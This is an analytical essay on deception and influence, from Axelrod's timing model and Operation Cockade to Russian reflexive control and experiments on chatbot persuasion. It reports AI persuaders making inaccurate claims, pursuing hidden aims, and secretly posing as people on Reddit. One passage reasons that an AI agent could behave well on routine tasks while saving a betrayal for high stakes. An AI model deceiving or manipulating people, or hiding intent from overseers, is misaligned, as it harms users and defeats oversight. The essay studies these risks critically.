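Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, considered the same problem from the deceiver's side. A trusted double agent, a broken code or a secret weapon can surprise an enemy, but using it will probably reveal it. The deceiver has to decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important, and if he waits too long, the enemy may discover it first.

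In a simplified example, an owner has an asset that works only once, and opportunities to use it come one at a time. Each opportunity has a 90 percent chance of being worth 1 and a 10 percent chance of being worth 10. Each time the owner saves the asset, he has a 5 percent chance of losing it before the next opportunity.

If he uses it at the first opportunity, he gains on average

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.9$$

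If he waits for a 10, he has a one-in-ten chance of getting it this round. Otherwise he is back where he started, provided the asset survives. The value $V$ of waiting is therefore

$$V = 0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 0.95 \times V$$

which gives $V = 1/0.145$, or about 6.9. He will lose the asset unused 31 percent of the time, but waiting is still worth more than three times as much as acting at once. It would remain the better choice unless the chance of losing a saved asset rose to about 47 percent a round.

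Waiting too long can also lead to a loss. Axelrod worked out a dice game in which waiting costs the player money. A player who acts on any roll wins an average of $7, and one who waits for a three or higher wins an average of $8.25, the best result. A player who insists on a six loses an average of $3.

Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, later applied the model to secret ways into an enemy's computers. They call the chance that an asset survives a round unused its *persistence*, and the chance that it survives being used its *stealth*. Waiting is better when persistence is high, stealth is low and the largest stakes are rare. Persistence can be very high. Over three years, other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the vulnerabilities found in two popular web browsers. If the stakes hardly vary, as for a thief with stolen credit card numbers, the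 owner should use the asset immediately.

Their historical examples are a weak test of the model. They argue that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, probably had low persistence, and that its makers therefore used it early. They suggest that Chinese spies used their methods at modest stakes because they expected low persistence or high stealth. Nobody measured either quantity beforehand, so almost any timing would fit the model. The model also assumes that the owner has no control over the stakes, whereas Egypt and Hamas chose their own moment.

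Someone who is saving a deception for when the stakes are high behaves just like an honest person when the stakes are low. If you thought there was a 10 percent chance that an agent was working for the enemy and waiting for something big, a hundred accurate reports on small matters should leave you at 10 percent. The reports rule out only an enemy agent who would have betrayed you over something small. The same is true of an AI agent that people have watched only on routine tasks.

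The useful evidence would be a record of how the agent behaved when a betrayal would have been very valuable, but such occasions are rare. This may be why Axelrod expected leaders to be overconfident about predicting their opponents when the stakes become large. He also thought that better technology for observing an opponent might increase the potential for surprise. That is plausible if observers mostly see routine behaviour, which makes them more confident without showing what the opponent will do in a crisis.

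People can sometimes change the stakes instead. Axelrod points out that a treaty can divide a troop withdrawal or an arms reduction into stages of roughly equal importance, so that breaking the agreement never suddenly becomes worth far more to either side.

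## When do such operations fail or harm their authors?

Cockade, the failed Allied deception of 1943, is well documented. The *History of COSSAC* (1944), an internal account by the Allied supreme headquarters (SHAEF), covers the planning staff that ran the operation and openly reports how little the Germans did in response.

### The invasion fleet that Germany ignored

By the spring of 1943 the Allies knew they could not launch a full invasion of France that year. Their chiefs of staff instead ordered a summer-long deception, Cockade, to hold German troops in the west and draw German fighters into battle with the much larger Allied air forces. Cockade had three parts: Starkey threatened the Pas de Calais, Wadham threatened Brittany, and Tindall threatened Stavanger in Norway.

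Starkey ended on 9 September, when 355 vessels, including Thames barges and pleasure steamers, sailed towards Boulogne. Combined Operations' *Operation Starkey*, a web history, describes them as all but empty. At nine in the morning, on a coded signal, the whole fleet turned round and went home. The Germans had fired a few guns and laid some mines when Allied minesweepers came out, but they hardly reacted to the fleet or to the weeks of bombing before it. Their fighters did not come up in force, and their troops went on leaving France for Italy, where the Allies landed at Salerno that day.

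The Germans had noticed the preparations, which Berlin radio described as considerable. SHAEF concluded that the Germans didn't believe an invasion was coming because the Allies had too few landing craft and were already fully engaged in the Mediterranean.

The planners had foreseen the problem, but each addition they made to answer one objection gave the Germans something else to doubt. Coldspur's *The Demise of PROSPER* quotes their plan of June 1943, in which they admitted that the ports of the Pas de Calais could supply only about nine divisions, so the Germans would not seriously believe in an invasion there alone. The planners therefore added Brittany. But Britain visibly lacked the landing craft for two landings, so in the Brittany story most of the troops had to sail straight from the United States.

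Other commanders had better uses for the ships and aircraft. The Admiralty refused to send two battleships that the planners wanted as bait, and the air staff objected to taking bombers off the attack on Germany. The planners also had to convince the Germans that the operation was real while convincing the French Resistance that it was not, because the Germans would have crushed a premature rising. The army told its own troops that they were on an exercise, despite protests from the propagandists who were trying to convince Germany otherwise.

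Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, may have believed the story. Coldspur cites the historian Michael Howard for the claim that Rundstedt feared a major landing as late as November. But the high command decided where divisions went, and it kept taking them away from him.

Tindall seems to have had no effect. The British commander in Scotland found no sign that the Germans had suspected anything. Yet the Germans kept their 12 divisions in Norway, which gives more reason to doubt that Fortitude North held them there in 1944.

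During Cockade, bombs meant for German guns near Boulogne hit the small resort of Le Portel and killed between 376 and 500 people, by different counts. The planners had drafted a press statement describing heavy enemy losses, but had to replace it with two sentences calling the exercise "most successful". They did gain practice in moving an invasion force to the coast, and they left the Germans with an inflated count of Allied divisions, which helped Fortitude the next year.

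### A feint and some decoys that misfired

A deception can also mislead the deceiver's own side. According to the usual account, British naval intelligence spread false reports in 1916 of a landing on the Belgian coast, and Germany sent troops there to meet it. Other British officers, who didn't know about the deception, saw the troops gathering and feared an invasion of England. The planners could have prevented the scare by telling more of their colleagues, but that would have made a leak more likely.

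An invasion scare in Kent that year may have had another cause. *The invasion of England* (Sutherland, 2016), an extract from the memoirs of a doctor serving with the Royal Marines, attributes it to a transmission error. The War Office had warned the regional army command that "enemy spies" in British uniform might land between North Foreland and Dover, but the word "spies" was lost in transmission, and the command ordered the marines to hold the coast at all costs. They spent two nights in trenches, and three elderly volunteers died of pneumonia after the first. The Admiralty knew nothing about the threatened invasion, and the War Office took two hours to find the message it had sent.

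Sutherland tells this as a good story and doesn't mention a feint, so he may be describing a different alarm. His account is still a reason for caution about the usual version. When a scare follows a feint, people can easily assume the feint caused it, even if the cause was a clerical error, which is much harder to remember.

In 1944 Germany's decoys revealed part of its plan to attack London with the V-2 rocket. Germany numbered the decoy sites it prepared, and the British used the numbers to estimate that it meant to fire 800 rockets a month, close to the intended rate of 900.

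Serial numbers can reveal a total to someone who has seen only a few of them. Suppose an army numbers its sites from 1 upwards without gaps, and the enemy finds five, numbered 4, 11, 17, 23 and 30. A standard estimate of the total takes the highest number, $m$, and adds an allowance for the sites beyond it that the enemy has not seen, based on the number found, $k$:

$$m + \frac{m}{k} - 1 = 30 + \frac{30}{5} - 1 = 35$$

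To estimate the rate of fire from the number of sites, the enemy also needs to know how many rockets each site could handle. Decoys can help the enemy work this out too, because they have to resemble real sites in scale and layout. Even an enemy who recognises them as decoys can learn from them what the real sites are like. Random labels would at least have hidden the total.

### Crimea, 2014

At the end of February 2014, armed men in uniforms without badges seized the regional parliament in Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula where Russia had a naval base. On 4 March President Putin denied that they were Russian soldiers and called them local self-defence forces. Russia annexed Crimea two weeks later. In April Putin acknowledged that Russian servicemen had backed those forces.

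De Kievit considers this a very successful use of reflexive control. Russia took the territory almost without bloodshed, before most observers had noticed. But the speed of the conquest doesn't show how much the denial contributed.

The denial did not fool the Ukrainian government. Its security council met on 28 February, and the minutes, published in 2016, show that the members knew the troops were Russian. The acting defence minister told them that the whole country could muster only about 5,000 combat-ready soldiers. The members also feared that resistance would give Russia an excuse for a much larger invasion, and they heard that the Americans and Germans were urging restraint for the same reason. Ukraine was coerced into holding back by its own weakness and Russia's threats, which would have worked just as well if Putin had admitted that the troops were Russian.

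The denial may have mattered more to other people. A Ukrainian sentry in Crimea might hesitate to shoot at men whose nationality was officially in doubt, and foreign governments that didn't want a confrontation could say they were waiting for confirmation. Annexation was only three weeks away, so a few days of hesitation would have helped Russia. But foreign governments had plenty of other reasons to hesitate.

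The success may have hurt Russia later. De Kievit suggests that it encouraged Russian leaders to rely on the same methods in 2022 and made Ukrainians more alert to them.

### How Russia misjudged Ukraine

When Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, riot police travelled with its front-line units. De Kievit reports that their job was to suppress unrest in Kyiv once the army had captured it. Putin publicly appealed to the Ukrainian army not to defend its government, Russian generals contacted their Ukrainian counterparts, and lower-ranking officers received text messages with the same appeal. Russia assumed that many Ukrainians would welcome a change of regime, or at least not fight for the existing one. Instead, the Ukrainian army had more volunteers than weapons, and civilians in the largely Russian-speaking south dug trenches.

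Russia badly misjudged how Ukrainians thought. In an undated essay, Wadenstrom blames the way information moves up through the Russian state. The FSB, Russia's security service, had greatly enlarged its Ukrainian department and built networks of agents and collaborators there. It was also responsible for reporting how well this work was going. An officer who had spent years and a large budget trying to gain influence had little reason to tell his superiors that he had gained hardly any.

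The habit is much older than the FSB. Soviet officials had a word, *pripiski*, for output that existed only in reports, and Uzbekistan claimed for years to have harvested cotton that nobody had grown. Wadenstrom argues that the Russian army of 2022 had the same weakness. It listed units as fully manned when they were not, and some of its troops went to war with civilian radios even though it had spent heavily on an encrypted radio system.

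Small exaggerations add up quickly if every level of a hierarchy makes one. Suppose that a unit is 60 percent ready for war and each of five levels raises the figure it receives by a tenth. The top level then reads

$$60 \times 1.1^5 \approx 97 \text{ percent}$$

Nobody in this chain has told a large lie, and several may know the figures are padded. The leaders at the top can't correct for the padding unless they have another way to find out, such as an inspection that bypasses the same officers.

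The explanation is plausible, but the invasion's failure is weak evidence for it. American officials, who did not depend on FSB reports, also expected Kyiv to fall within days. Anyone who compared the two armies on paper and remembered 2014 could have made the same mistake. Wadenstrom concedes that it is hard to establish how the false picture arose, since Putin may have preferred reports that agreed with him. Wadenstrom also points out that the plan might have worked despite the false picture. Russian troops landed at Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, on the first day, and if they had kept the runway open, transport aircraft could have brought in about a thousand more.

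Russia's deception of the Ukrainian army seems to have gone better. Before the invasion, Russia presented its build-up as an exercise and sent landing ships from the Baltic to the Black Sea in full view of NATO. Ukraine kept its best units near the Donbas, the eastern region where the two sides had been fighting since 2014, and Russian troops near Kyiv outnumbered the defenders twelve to one. De Kievit thinks the deception contributed to this. However, an army that has fought in one region for eight years will probably keep its best units there anyway.

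### Did nuclear threats slow Western aid?

On the first day of the invasion, Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never known, and three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. Russian officials have made many more such threats since. The threats may be sincere rather than deceptive, but they fit what Major General Ionov called power pressure.

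Wadenstrom argues that the threats did not stop Western aid but affected when it arrived and what restrictions came with it. The essay offers no evidence for this, but some exists. In March 2022 the Pentagon rejected a Polish plan to send fighter aircraft to Ukraine through an American base, partly because Russia might see it as an escalation. That July Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Biden was withholding long-range ATACMS missiles partly to avoid "the road towards a third world war". The United States sent a shorter-range version in autumn 2023 and did not let Ukraine fire ATACMS into Russia until November 2024.

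The delays have other possible explanations. The Pentagon had limited stocks of the missile, crews need training for new weapons, and a dispute in Congress held up American aid for months in the winter of 2023–24. The restrictions on use are better evidence, because a shortage can't explain why Ukraine was not allowed to hit targets in Russia with missiles it already had. Fear of escalation is by far the most likely reason for the restrictions.

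This fear could have arisen without the threats. Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads, and American presidents avoided direct war with Moscow throughout the Cold War, whatever its leaders said. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk in autumn 2022 that Russia would use nuclear weapons. If American officials were relying on secret intelligence about that risk, Putin's speeches may have added little. The evidence supports the claim that nuclear danger limited Western aid, but it is much less clear that the public threats limited it further.

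Russia's nuclear threats may also have become less effective with repetition, as false alarms do. Western governments went on to supply tanks, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles, and Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. A loss of credibility would hurt Russia if it wanted its next warning to deter anyone, and would endanger everyone if that warning were serious.

### Control or coincidence?

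King (2017), in *Reflexive Control and Disinformation in Putin's Wars*, writes that Russia has "essentially achieved Reflexive Control" over its opponents, and he treats frequent use of the theory in recent conflicts as proof that it works. But armies often repeat methods that don't work, and Russia's failures in 2022 involved many of the methods used in those earlier conflicts.

Sceptics, including to some extent the Institute for the Study of War, reply that analysts credit Russia with decisions its opponents made for their own reasons. In June 2022, for example, Ukraine rejected a Russian ultimatum to surrender the city of Sievierodonetsk, then withdrew its troops a week later. De Kievit thinks the earlier destruction of Mariupol may have influenced the withdrawal by showing Ukraine what happens to cities that hold out. But Russian forces had almost surrounded Sievierodonetsk, and commanders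 often withdraw troops from a city before they are cut off.

The same disagreement applies to more recent events. Abbott's *Russia’s Drone Machinations* (August 2026) interprets drone flights from Russian-linked tankers as reflexive control aimed at NATO's decisions, and cites at least 39 drone incidents in Europe in September and October 2025. Wadenstrom suggests that Russia may want such operations to make European countries spend on their own defence instead of on Ukraine. On that theory, a government that buys anti-drone weapons has done what Russia wanted. But the purchase also makes NATO harder to attack, so another analyst could just as easily call it a Russian failure. Wadenstrom admits that intent is "exceedingly difficult to establish" in one such case, involving a drone carrying explosives at Leipzig airport. Its operators may have meant it to explode or to be found.

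To settle the matter, historians would need Russian minutes like Hamas's, and records of the Western discussions before each decision. Memoirs are less reliable, because a former official who delayed a weapon may prefer to blame the risk of nuclear war rather than a shortage or an election.

Researchers could test whether Russian threats delayed weapons for Ukraine even before the archives open. For each type of weapon Ukraine requested, they could record the date of the request, any Russian threat about that specific weapon, the available stocks, the training time and the date of approval. If the threats worked, governments should have taken longer to approve the weapons Russia singled out than others that were equally scarce and hard to use. The comparison would still tend to exaggerate the effect, because Russia is most likely to issue threats about the most powerful weapons, and governments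 would hesitate longest over those anyway.

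## How far can current AI move what people believe and do?

Historians can rarely say what the target of a deception would have done without it. Researchers who study AI persuasion can estimate this more easily because they can choose at random who talks to a persuasive chatbot. They typically ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. The effect, in percentage points, is the difference in average final rating between the people the chatbot tried to persuade and a control group. An effect of ten points can mean that everyone moved a little or a few people moved a lot.

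### Nine minutes of argument

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. Each of 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9.4 points. A 200-word message from the same AI was much less persuasive than a conversation. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

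*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on voters in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Each chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. More than 2,000 Americans took part, for about six minutes each, and the chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The shifts in Canada and Poland were around ten points. The points are on a rating scale, so a 3.9-point shift doesn't mean that 3.9 percent of likely Trump voters changed sides. The shifts are still larger than political adverts usually achieve, and *Persuading voters* reports that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

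### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The 2025 experiments in Britain varied the models and their instructions to find out what makes AI more persuasive. Bigger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, the same size but post-trained differently, were 3.5 points apart, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

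The researchers also tried training for persuasion directly, using 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least a dozen replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small model, which anyone can download and run, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. The method depends on feedback. These researchers had before-and-after ratings from tens of thousands of people, while the British deceivers of 1944 had to infer from decrypted signals what a few German officers thought.

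The effect was 8.3 points when the chatbot was told only to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 points when it was told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Two techniques that persuasion researchers recommend did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences.

The successful methods all used many factual claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in effect between versions. The researchers couldn't say why. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the items on it.

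Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, and never more than one. This fits poorly with reflexive control, which depends on knowing one particular opponent. But the chatbots received at most the person's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and nine facts such as age, gender and party, far less than Leonenko wanted to know about a commander. The experiments therefore show that basic personal data adds little, but leave open how much a detailed file would add. Some other researchers have found larger gains from messages tailored to a psychological profile.

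However, AI may not need to understand its target very well. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), people were better than OpenAI's o3 at a game in which the persuader had to work out what the target valued and choose what to reveal. But o3 was better than people at persuading real people in open conversation. That test involved only 79 people, but the result fits the British finding that chatbots can succeed by supplying many arguments instead of choosing the right one.

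### More claims, fewer of them true

An AI fact-checker judged 81 percent of the claims in the 2025 experiments accurate, and its ratings closely matched those of professionals. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78 percent to 62. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered accuracy by about 2 points in the downloadable models. The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, with nearly 30 percent of the claims inaccurate.

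The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes will run out of good ones, and once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, false claims gave no additional advantage. Telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

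In the election experiments, similarly, the chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. David Rand, a senior researcher on both projects, told AIhub that even arguments made of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". A fact-checker's score therefore only partly measures how honest a chatbot is.

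In the 2026 experiments described below, people were bad at noticing when a persuader made false claims. The share of its claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought it had lied or made things up. They felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

### Chatbots against human persuaders

A chatbot can be persuasive without being more persuasive than a person. Earlier evidence on whether chatbots outperform people was mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined seven studies and found that the results depended heavily on context. Some comparisons also tested chatbots and people under different conditions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), every chatbot beat a human advocate on immigration, but the human appeared in a video of a minute or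 less, while the chatbots held a conversation and wrote roughly 600 words.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who were paid for successful persuasion. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and were paid for correct answers. Some took it alone, and others chatted with Claude or a human, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 percent of the time and the answer a human argued for 59.9 percent of the time.

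| Quiz takers | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Alone | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude therefore did slightly more harm when it argued for wrong answers than good when it argued for right ones. But its lead over the human persuaders, about 13 points on the first question, shrank by about one point with each later question. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed Claude less often afterwards, 60.5 percent of the time instead of 72.6. Those who caught a human persuader arguing for a wrong answer went on trusting that person about as much as before. In a second experiment, a Chinese model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human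 persuaders from the first.

The human persuaders in that study were ordinary people recruited online. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models against much stronger human persuaders, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000, but the models moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. The models also beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6. Among people who began on the opposite side, 48 percent came to support the AI's position, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders.

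The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by only one point, which could have been chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters.

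So the AI's advantage in this experiment was speed, and the rules made the humans slower than they might be elsewhere. Human participants couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing until the other person had replied. A campaign could close some of the gap by giving its staff ready-made answers. The result also applies only to text, so it doesn't cover the effects of voice, face and position when a canvasser speaks to someone on a doorstep or a minister speaks across a table.

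Liu and colleagues instead attributed Claude's lead to its use of more words of total certainty, such as "completely". But the AI models in the contest with experts used fewer such words than the humans and still won, so confident language is unlikely to be the general explanation.

Telling people they are talking to a machine may not protect them either. The voters in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI wrote all the replies but the researchers told some participants that their partner was human. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more.

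### Signing, giving and voting

People can change how they rate a political opinion without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions directly in 14,779 British adults. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could visit a separate website and sign a real petition, which required giving their name and email address and agreeing to receive updates. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, a persuasive chatbot increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. It also increased donations to the organisation behind the petition by about 8 pence a person.

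The chatbot versions that changed opinions most didn't gain the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Telling the chatbot to concentrate on facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies gained the most signatures, at 23.7 points. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but gained signatures mainly among people who did.

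That is a problem for most of the research on AI persuasion, which measures only opinions. It also supports the American manuals' distinction between "think" and "do". An influencer who wants people to act may do better to find those who already agree and give them an easy next step than to convert anyone. As with Magruder's principle, some of those people might have acted anyway, but here the control group shows how many would have signed without persuasion.

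In the last of the contests with experts, canvassers and an AI each asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. Both amounts are small, and nobody knows whether the AI would still raise more than the canvassers if both asked for £50 a month.

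In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied manipulation as well as ordinary persuasion. The researchers asked 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to make a decision about public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden aim, and others read one-sided cards. The AI was most successful with investments, including when people could stake a small bonus on their choice, and least successful with supplements.

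When the researchers told the AI to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3 percent of its replies in the policy conversations contained one, compared with 8.8 percent when they gave it only the aim. Yet the extra manipulation made no significant difference to people's beliefs or actions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, although casting some group as an enemy was associated with more. This is mildly reassuring about crude manipulation, but it also means that counting manipulative phrases is a poor way to measure an AI's influence.

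The main results are easier to compare side by side.

| Experiment | Comparison | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy issues, 2025 | People who had no persuasive chat | 9.4 points of opinion | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | Usual effects of political adverts | 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters | About a third left after a month |
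| Liu and colleagues, quiz | Paid human persuaders | Quiz takers followed Claude 7.6 points more often | Lead shrank within ten questions |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, contest with experts | Elite debaters; canvassers | 4.6 and 5.9 points more than the humans | 1.5 points more than all human persuaders after 5–10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Canvassers | 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus | No detectable difference after 4.5 months |
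| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | People who had a neutral chat | 12.8 and 19.7 points more signatures | No figure |

Voting falls somewhere between belief and action. Lin and colleagues asked people how likely they were to vote and which candidate they would choose, but survey answers may not match what people do in an election.

None of these experiments tested an official on a decision in his or her own field. The participants were mostly volunteers from online panels, and the largest sums of real money involved were a few pounds. An intelligence officer or a general knows the subject better, has colleagues who can object, and may lose a career or a battle by being wrong. Such officials have been deceived throughout this history despite their expertise, but usually through false evidence in channels they trusted. Being argued into a decision by a chatbot is different, and results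 about petitions and £1 bonuses provide very little evidence about whether it could happen to them.

### The sceptics' case

Participants in an experiment have agreed to give a message their attention, usually for money, but people in real life can delete it. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a *Science* news feature, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI.

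American campaigns ran into the same problem before the midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns whose chatbots could hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that in one campaign only 1.7 percent of the voters who received messages replied. Suppose that everyone who replied moved by 12.9 points, the immediate effect that the contest with experts found among people the researchers later surveyed again. The average shift among all the voters on the campaign's list would be

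$$0.017 \times 12.9 \approx 0.2 \text{ points}$$

That effect would also fade. When the researchers returned to their participants five to ten months later, the 12.9-point effect had fallen to 1.9 points, which would reduce the campaign's average shift to 0.03 points. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Some persuasion fades more slowly. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent, and the reduction persisted two months later. Corrections to false factual beliefs may last longer than changes in political preferences, because news and friends keep reinforcing people's original preferences.

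Tadepalli also argues that if AI were persuasive, its effect should have been visible in the midterm results. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of spending on AI-generated adverts, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, since polls are wrong for many reasons and the Republicans might have done worse without the adverts. Also, conversations moved people in the experiments, and adverts aren't conversations. His figure for replies supports his case much better.

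One test outside the laboratory points the other way. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. According to Linch, the AI was more persuasive there than about 98 percent of users. It also lied freely, posing as a rape victim in one case and as a trauma counsellor in another. Nobody paid the readers to read the comments. However, people go to ChangeMyView to ask others to change their minds, so this audience was more open to persuasion than most.

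People may also learn to resist AI persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who first did an exercise role-playing a model in training had 42 percent lower odds of giving in to an AI persuader. If half of them would otherwise have given in, about 37 percent would do so after the exercise.

Linch places current AI between an average person and an average professional persuader, if persuasion includes building relationships, reaching an audience and influencing whole groups as well as making arguments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly accepts the experimental results but thinks turning that ability into influence may be harder. Both judgements seem reasonable. AI is already more persuasive than experts in text when the other person has agreed to listen, but its main limitation is getting people to listen.

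### Assistants that people already trust

This limitation matters much less for an assistant that people consult every day, because they start the conversation themselves. In their paper on the contests with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and that some of these conversations are about politics. The conversations are private, so no rival canvasser or other forum user is there to contradict the AI. MI5 took two years to make Garbo a source whose opinions the Germans asked for, while a popular assistant gets to the same position by being useful.

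The experiments described here say little about what happens then. Their persuaders were strangers, and most conversations lasted less than a quarter of an hour. Repetition could make up for some of the fading. Suppose that someone has one persuasive conversation a month, that each adds 10 points, and that 40 percent of the accumulated effect survives until the next. The total just after a conversation would level off at

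$$\frac{10}{1 - 0.4} \approx 17 \text{ points}$$

More frequent conversations would raise the limit on AI's influence if their effects add up, but they may not. Claude's lead in the quiz shrank within ten questions, mostly because people stopped following it when it argued for wrong answers. An assistant that often misled its users would probably lose their trust in the same way, but one that was honest about nearly everything and misleading about a single subject might keep it.

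There is some evidence, though thin, from a longer relationship. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) reports on a simulated romance scam, in which the scammer builds a relationship before making a request. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human scammers and were more likely to do what it asked. Complying with a request in a simulation is much easier than sending a stranger your savings, but the result counts against the idea that AI can only win arguments.

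Some people expect much stronger effects. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman in general. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. A very capable AI could do this without tricks, and could be far better than any human at finding actions that benefit both the other person and itself. This is plausible for business deals and political compromises, but less relevant to the situations in military theory, where one side usually wants the other to do something harmful to itself and so can't truthfully argue that the action is in the other's interest.

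The measurements so far don't show persuasion growing as quickly as other AI abilities. The most persuasive combination in the 2025 experiments had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, while the leading models in the first two contests with experts averaged 13.9. This comparison is rough because the issues and methods differed, and GPT-4o was among the models in both. There may be a limit to how far anyone will move in one conversation, whoever is arguing. If so, a more capable AI would gain influence mainly by having more conversations with more people, or by acting in ways that change what those people see in the world.

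## What influence work have states and their contractors handed to AI?

Unlike researchers who test AI persuasion, a state that wants to influence foreigners has to find its own audience, usually while hiding its identity. Chinese and American military planners want AI to help with this, and the uses they describe go well beyond anything investigators have caught anyone doing.

### What the armed forces want

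In 2003 China's armed forces adopted a doctrine called the "three warfares", which covers public opinion, psychological and legal warfare. Legal warfare uses legal arguments to justify China's actions and restrict an opponent's. Chinese military writers now also use a broader term, "cognitive domain operations", for attempts to influence how people perceive events, process information and make decisions.

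The security blogger Krypt3ia, in *China's cognitive war machine* (2026), summarises several Chinese papers on using AI for influence work. In 2023, researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy set out six stages: profile the audience, capture its attention, shape how it interprets information, encourage the desired reaction, intervene where necessary, and monitor the results. This is close to the American "see, think, do", with research added at the beginning and feedback at the end. Feedback is easy to collect on social media, where anyone can count the replies to a post, but replies show only what people are willing to say in public, which may have little to do with what they decide.

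A May 2026 publication from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control describes future AI agents that maintain a false identity, remember earlier conversations and coordinate with one another. Other researchers, associated with the Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University, have studied simulated populations, on which a planner could test a message before using it on real people. Krypt3ia points out that a simulated population may accept propaganda that a real one would reject, and reports that the Chinese researchers acknowledge many of the limitations. The papers are evidence of what these researchers find promising, but not of what the Chinese military has built.

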